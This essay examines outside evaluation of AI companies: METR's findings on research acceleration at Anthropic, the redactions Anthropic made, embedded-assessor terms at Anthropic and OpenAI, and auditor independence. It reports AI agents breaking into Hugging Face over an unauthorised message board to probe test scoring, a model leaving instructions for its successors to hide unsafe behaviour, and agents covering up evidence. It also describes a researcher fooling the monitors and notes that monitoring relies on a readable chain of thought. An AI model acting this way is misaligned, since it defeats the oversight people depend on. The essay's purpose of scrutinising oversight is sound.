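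Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold, or that the company thought it could plausibly have passed it already. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

Anthropic said in September that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. That statement can't be compared directly with METR's figure of 1.9, which is the ratio of the present rate to the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 and includes changes from any cause.

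METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the speed-up due to AI. If the earlier rate is 1, the present rate is *A*, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the present rate without AI's contribution would be 1 + 0.2(*A* − 1). The speed-up is *A* divided by this number.

| Present rate (*A*) | Rate without AI's 80% of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
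| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

At METR's central estimate, the speed-up is 1.7, which is less than 2, so Anthropic's September statement is correct, but at the top of the range it is wrong. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing to research in the earlier period, which is unlikely. If AI had already made research 25% faster in that period, the rate without AI would have been 0.8 then and 1.0 now, and the middle row would give a speed-up of exactly 2.

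The two statements are therefore only just compatible, and even that depends on a percentage that METR describes as a guess. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The evidence doesn't quite settle that, but it does show that a plain "not yet" was too confident. If the threshold is supposed to trigger precautions in time, Anthropic should probably act as if it has already reached it.

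### What Anthropic removed

In the pilot and the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic redacted its own report and METR commented on the redactions. In November, Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's investigation. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

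METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. These redactions were far more serious than the earlier ones by the pilot's materiality criterion. METR acknowledged that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

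Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

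The roadmap argument is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, few people who worry about the pace of AI should want it to publish the method. But the same facts are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to which redaction. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August report when it had expressed more doubt in the private version. It could have admitted that doubt publicly without giving its rivals a method.

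Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". thezvi was more forgiving and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also recommended that Congress subpoena the full version, an idea he credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena would be a sensible answer to McCandlish, because the need to keep a document from competitors is no reason to keep it from everybody. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so a second group of qualified readers might well reach a different estimate.

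When METR's findings came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of progress, the company's position under its safety policy, and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic's published estimates had already been rising. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card gave a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR reported 1.9.

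### The other chapters of the August report

METR published a separate review of the chapter on misalignment on 20 October, more than two months after the report. The review of the research chapter took almost twelve weeks. In the pilot, by contrast, METR could get mistakes corrected before publication. A late review can still improve the next report, but by the time it comes out, many people will have read only the company's version.

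The August report also covered chemical and biological weapons, which are more SecureBio's field than METR's. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating did not go above "low". It also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

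The gap shows a limit to any review of a written argument. If a company writes that its filters block requests for help with a known pathogen, a reviewer can judge whether working filters would be enough, but would have to test the live system or check its logs to find out whether the filters are working. Interviews with Anthropic's staff would probably not have revealed the problem, because they had not noticed it themselves for most of a year.

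A reviewer who reads a report chapter by chapter may also overlook what the company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought it odd that Anthropic did not include cyberattacks among its core threats. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not used it. A request from the trust would have depended a little less on the executives whose argument was under review.

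### Four companies in one report

The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes METR's plan to combine its assessments of individual companies into a public assessment of the whole industry. This would draw on real-world harms, tests of the most advanced models and extrapolation, as well as the companies' own information. The resulting Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, did not start from a company's own document.

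Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round, which concerned the AI agents they used internally. This approach has an advantage over reviewing a risk report, because METR chooses the questions and can put the same ones to companies that have never published one. However, each company could still decide which of its non-public evidence appeared. Comparisons between the companies may therefore be misleading, since one that shared a lot and approved most of it might look worse than one that approved little.

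According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR's list of publications mentions several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR nevertheless concluded that a current model would find this very hard. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors reading those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A model usually has to plan in a chain of thought that the company can read. The argument holds unless a model can plan without writing anything down, which was METR's main worry about Opus 4 in the pilot review.

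The exercise is a useful supplement to a risk report because someone who has actually switched off a monitor knows more about the monitoring than a company that describes it or a reviewer who asks how it was checked. The findings about Anthropic don't show how good the monitors were at Google or Meta.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident investigator starts out knowing that something went wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, three people from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR accepts no compensation for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*.

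On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the outside investigators published their own accounts. METR focused on how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also examined the agents' motive, which a list of the systems they broke into would not have revealed. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If that is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the incentive to attack, and OpenAI would need to look at why its agents put so much effort into the scoring system.

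METR called the six-day investigation "brief", which seems fair, since METR had spent the equivalent of one person working for more than 25 weeks on the speed of Anthropic's research. Six days would hardly be enough for the training-data ablations that METR itself listed among the things such an inquiry might need. The investigation was therefore much better suited to establishing what the agents did than what in their training had led them to do it.

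Investigators also depend on the company's records being complete. If an agent can alter its own logs, someone investigating later may reach the wrong conclusion about what happened. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies treat the tools that record what their models do as critical to security.

Less is known about the break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out during tests. METR is still investigating the hacking incidents, according to the Indian Express, which describes that inquiry as separate from METR's November report on research speed. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on Anthropic's incidents, so the public has mainly Anthropic's own account of them.

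## What can evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see and publish?

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually on its machines, and can use some of its internal systems and question some of its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such programmes in autumn 2026. Anthropic gives six people from METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff and cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI gives four organisations narrower access, on terms that vary by organisation.

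### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give its own evaluators the same access as an employee. The same day Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR.

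That is a demanding standard if taken literally. A new member of a safety team can usually search the code, read old discussions and ask the person who built a monitor why it ignores certain alerts. Much of the useful information turns up by accident, in documents nobody would have thought to request. But employees aren't free to publish what they find. The phrase covers only what evaluators can see, so each company still had to agree with them on what they could publish.

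Ten days later, OpenAI named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such a delay, because an attacker could use a flaw that the company hasn't yet repaired. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that a company broke its own rules, since no attacker can exploit that.

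METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that for experiments on unreleased models, METR ideally wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

### A trial run at OpenAI

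OpenAI had tried embedding outsiders before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

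METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had also assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the version that replaced it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. They had agreed to publish no more than that and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions.

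That last restriction probably hurts readers more than the brevity does. When a summary may not mark its gaps, readers don't know where to be careful and can't tell whether the company removed nothing or removed the most important paragraph. The two groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

The trial gave outsiders much deeper access than METR had a month earlier, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. But OpenAI could still decide which details the outsiders were allowed to publish.

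### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the material to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

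Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The terms Anthropic settled on vary by tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
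- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

The six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space, and internal tools and systems roughly like those of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement may be more valuable than the laptops, because employees who feel free to talk can bring up problems the evaluators had never considered. Evaluators who have to name the right people and documents in advance will mostly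 confirm suspicions they already had.

The comparison with the risk teams is sensible, but if Anthropic's training staff don't tell those teams something, METR's evaluators may not see it either.

### Unseen or merely unpublished?

Accounts of Anthropic's terms differ on whether METR is barred from seeing some information or only from publishing it. CNA's fuller report states that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's shorter report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gives almost the same list as grounds for redaction, though it includes only "certain" architecture details. UA.News also treats the list as grounds for redaction. If these two accounts are right, METR may be able to examine at least some of this material but can't publish it.

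The difference hardly matters for privileged legal advice, but it could matter a great deal for architecture. METR's confidence that current models can't easily get past Anthropic's monitors depends on a readable chain of thought, and a change in architecture might let a model plan more without writing it down. An evaluator who knew of such a change but couldn't describe it could still warn the public that an important safety argument had become weaker. Without permission to look, the evaluator might keep repeating the argument after it had stopped being true.

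Anthropic also has good reason to keep its customers' conversations private, and many customers would leave if it didn't. But logs of real use are the best evidence of whether safeguards work outside a test. Evaluators who can't see these logs have to rely on summaries by Anthropic's staff or on whatever data the staff can anonymise.

Whichever account is right, Anthropic has given up the veto that OpenAI had over METR's June evaluation. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR couldn't prove to readers that a redaction was unjustified, but it could say it thought so, which most companies would rather avoid.

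### SecureBio and Faculty

SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

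An unrestricted biology review could contain instructions that nobody should publish, which is a reason to start small, but redaction would deal with that risk. A general power of approval also lets a company block an unwelcome judgement that contains nothing hazardous. It is awkward for Anthropic to keep that power on this subject, because it had gone eleven months without noticing the gap in its classifiers. SecureBio's opinion would be more useful to readers if they knew that Anthropic could not have blocked it.

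Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Reports of the October announcement don't give Faculty's tier, but Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

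### METR's November report and the new terms

METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research was not a product of embedded evaluation, although it came out three weeks after the announcement. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded programme. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories reported in October.

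Even under those older terms, METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic left that judgement in, although it redacted most of the best evidence from METR's main report.

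If the October categories are as narrow as they sound, Anthropic should find it harder to remove the best evidence from a report by the embedded team. Staff interviews about how much time AI saves them are not customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But the published lists seem to be examples and may be incomplete, and Anthropic's announcement describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive. We will know more when METR publishes its first embedded assessment. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, the categories are not narrow in practice.

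### What OpenAI's assessors will examine

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro, it promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is weaker wording than Altman's in September. The resources include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

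**Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Besides the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, they will assess three others:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring subversion out.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Subversion here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. In the first stage, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data, records of interventions in training, and the behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can see the results of reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, along with the rewards and any available reasoning. This access is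 a real improvement on guessing at a model's incentives from its behaviour.

The claims depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence, because a model that successfully hid its sabotage would produce the same record. Apollo seems to have organised its work with this in mind. It will publish one report on training incentives and another that covers evaluations, internal use and detectability together.

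Much also depends on how subversion is defined. According to UA.News, OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. That would count heavily against the claim about training incentives if the definition is broad, but it might not count at all if subversion requires some larger plan against OpenAI. Apollo's report will be much more useful if Apollo states which definition it used and who chose it.

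OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo will often be unable to tell whether OpenAI has kept that promise, since the same file can contain both a damaging record and a valuable trade secret. But Apollo has said it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

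**METR** is to carry out two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can query checkpoints from the run, read transcripts of what the model did and see the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors again, but the two sides had only preliminarily agreed to it at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

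Restricting METR to one run leaves out everything that happens in the others. But choosing the largest run gives OpenAI little room to pick one it already knows to be clean, and that run is a reasonable place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). OpenAI runs these tests after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will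 publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access.

At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. This restriction affects a central part of the programme, because OpenAI said the first phase would focus on models during training and internal use. If Transluce found that an internal model had deceived its testers and that OpenAI's evaluations had missed it, Transluce would have to leave the result out of the public report.

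Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee is supposed to be independent of OpenAI's management and might well act on a serious finding. But it belongs to the organisation under examination, so this arrangement is closer to a good internal audit than to an external one.

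### An assessment for OpenAI's own researchers

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Its researchers will use the company's platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. On paper, this may be the deepest technical access any of the four will have, but it least resembles an audit. OpenAI named its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work, and thezvi thought it looked much like contract work.

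Suppose Goodfire finds, halfway through a training run, that a model is starting to represent its tests differently from real use. It tells OpenAI's engineers, they change the training data, and Goodfire no longer sees the difference. The model may now be safer, but nobody has checked any of OpenAI's public claims. Goodfire is also partly responsible for the result, so it would be judging its own advice if someone later asked it whether the training was sound.

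An auditor in the same position would have to record what it found, compare it with what the company had said, and tell outsiders whether the company was right. It would also have to consider whether the sign disappeared because the problem was gone or because the engineers had trained the model until the detector no longer picked it up. A good contractor would ask that too, but would not be expected to report the answer to anyone outside OpenAI.

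Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Those publications could be valuable research, but they won't support an opinion on OpenAI's safety unless Goodfire also commits to reporting failures that OpenAI would prefer to keep private.

### How attestation works

Apollo can't publish an employee's account unless something else confirms it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was not running for a week in October, Apollo can check the logs for the gap and, subject to redaction, report it if it's there. If the logs are missing or unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal, though presumably not what the engineer said.

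A fair reason for this rule is that employees misremember things, and one engineer may not know that a second monitor was running. A formal statement is also more useful than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI would have to answer for it if it were false.

But the rule must affect what people are willing to say. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something, it reveals what it has heard. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, and if only a few of them work on the monitor, OpenAI can quickly guess who spoke. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, they can't have a substantive conversation until Apollo has involved OpenAI. Few people with a serious complaint would accept those conditions. METR had asked for private interviews about a month earlier.

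### The terms compared

The table covers the three arrangements for which the most detailed terms are public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR, apparently, within risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed with OpenAI: four claims, specific models and periods | Agreed with OpenAI: its post-training alignment tests |
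| Systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and training records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages all employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Not covered in Transluce's published terms |
| Internal messages | Not stated | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
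| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can describe and dispute them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
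| Length | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |

METR has better terms at Anthropic than the other evaluators have at OpenAI on almost every row of the table. The difference in redaction is smaller than it looks, because nobody has yet seen how either company uses its redaction rights. The differences in staff contact and scope are more certain, because they affect the work from the first day.

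### Narrow scope, no Slack and six people

The strongest complaints about OpenAI's programme are about what assessors can't access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought it was odd to compare someone with those restrictions to an employee.

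Not having access to OpenAI's Slack is a significant loss for evaluators. A safety document records what a team decided, often after somebody has tidied it up, while the messages show who objected, what the team tried first and which problem it put off until after the release. OpenAI might reasonably answer that its Slack also contains personal matters and business secrets unrelated to safety. That would justify keeping some channels closed, but not all of them.

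OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if all of this is true, the access is not employee-like. thezvi fairly concluded that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible assessors when no one was forcing it to, but that it has not kept Altman's promise.

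Anthropic's programme has drawn a different objection. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell answered that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice behind them. He expected METR's people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

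METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, six full-time evaluators could complete perhaps ten such investigations a year if they did nothing else. That is enough to cover the main chapters of a risk report properly, but hardly enough to follow every model, security practice and incident as well. Apollo's six people, working full time for four months, would have about 26 person-weeks for each of their four claims. A team of six therefore looks too small for Anthropic but about the right size for the much narrower job at OpenAI. Critics who want a broader scope at OpenAI should also ask for many more evaluators.

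AI could help an embedded team read a company's records, but not yet reliably. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An embedded team that uses AI this way will cover more records, but it will have to trust summaries it can't fully check.

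### December 2026 and the other companies

OpenAI's programme will produce little evidence before 2027. Transluce's six weeks run until mid-January. It expects a fuller assessment with broader access to follow early in the year, but the two sides haven't settled the details. Apollo did not announce a start date. Even if it began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, its four months would last until mid-March.

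Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but the embedded programmes announced in October and November involve only Anthropic and OpenAI, and the coverage mentions no embedded assessor at the other four. Google and Meta let METR study their internal models early in 2026, but neither has publicly offered it anything like the desks and laptops it now has at Anthropic.

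## Who chooses and pays the auditors, and can they speak freely?

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the outsiders who now work inside them, and OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. A company that picks its own auditor can choose not to invite the auditor back, may pay the fee, and holds the information the auditor will need next time. Any of these can lead the auditor to write a milder report, even if everyone involved is honest.

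### How dependence softens a report

Suppose an evaluator attacks a company's monitoring system 40 times and gets past it three times. The evaluator could write that the monitoring caught more than 90% of the attacks, or that a model that kept trying would probably get through. Both sentences are true, but they would give readers very different impressions.

Some evaluators naturally choose milder wording. If a company hires one of them, it gets a mild report that the evaluator sincerely believes, without pressuring anyone.

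Evaluators may soften their criticism because they worry about not being invited back. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. Reuters reports that they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

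That was candid of them, and their motive was probably good, since the public would lose if companies stopped inviting outside evaluators. That motive may also be harder to resist than greed, because evaluators who soften a sentence to protect future investigations can feel that they are acting responsibly, while those who do it for money know that something is wrong.

A fee also gives an auditor who needs the next contract a reason to keep the client happy. Free use of a company's models can have a similar effect. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The theft of METR's API key in March showed that the free computing is worth a lot of money.

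The company also knows far more than the auditor about which doubts it can answer. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report, it withdrew or softened several objections after private explanations from Anthropic. Those explanations may all have been accurate, but a company's staff have much more reason to look for facts that answer an objection than for facts that strengthen it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data.

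Evaluators are in a poor position to insist on better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but then got only four.

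Evaluators that depend on a company sometimes criticise it anyway. In May 2026 METR reported that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. METR criticised the employee survey behind the claim for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't lead Anthropic to drop it. But METR is the best-known group in the field, and a company that dropped it would attract attention, which a smaller evaluator could not count on.

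### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how AI companies' control over their auditors affects audit reports. The best causal evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A full audit would have cost more than that at most plants in the study, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

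The trial covered all 473 plants subject to the audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
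| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | A 20% chance, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year: fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant made the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the existing system so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two groups of auditors.

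Under the existing system, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the back-check showed it was above. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention there. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. They also had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

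Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. This let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat finding most likely to apply to AI is that changing the terms of the work changed what the same firms reported. So it is not enough to defend an evaluator by pointing to the integrity of its staff, as people often do.

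Formal safeguards were not enough either. Gujarat's existing rules required auditors to requalify every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. A conflict-of-interest policy or a rotation rule may help an AI evaluator, but neither would probably be enough on its own.

Back-checks could work for some AI tests. A second group could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's attempts to get past a filter, on the same version of the model, and compare the results. Back-checks would work less well for a judgement such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of about two. Another group with the same evidence might reach a different number, and nobody could check by measurement which was right.

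Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms with similar skills in the first year of the trial. The AI field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and their skills differ, so it would make little sense to randomly assign a biosecurity group such as SecureBio to examine a training run for deception.

The effect on emissions also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. More honest reports about an AI company might change nothing if nobody with power over the company acted on them.

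Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show that paying auditors from a central pool would be enough. They argue that the changes support each other, because without back-checks a plant could bribe its auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The trial also doesn't show how an auditor behaves when it takes no fee but needs the company's permission to work, which is METR's position. Gujarat's auditors reported false results, which is much more serious than softening the wording of a report, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators have done the same.

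### Who pays for AI evaluations

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the usual warning about auditors who earn other income from a client. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. American law afterwards restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, but companies still chose and paid their auditors.

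Accenture is in a somewhat similar position at Anthropic, which named it as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Accenture's subsidiary Faculty leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. NPR says the group promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies, and found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

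If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, consultants at its parent company, Accenture, would find it harder to sell Claude to their clients. Accenture would have a reason to want a favorable report even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. He may well intend to run the evaluation that way, but the conflict comes from Accenture's consulting business, which he doesn't run.

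METR is funded by donations and says it accepts free access and computing from AI companies, but no payment from them or their employees. It applies the same rule to investigations like the one it carried out at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so at least for now it can afford to refuse companies' money.

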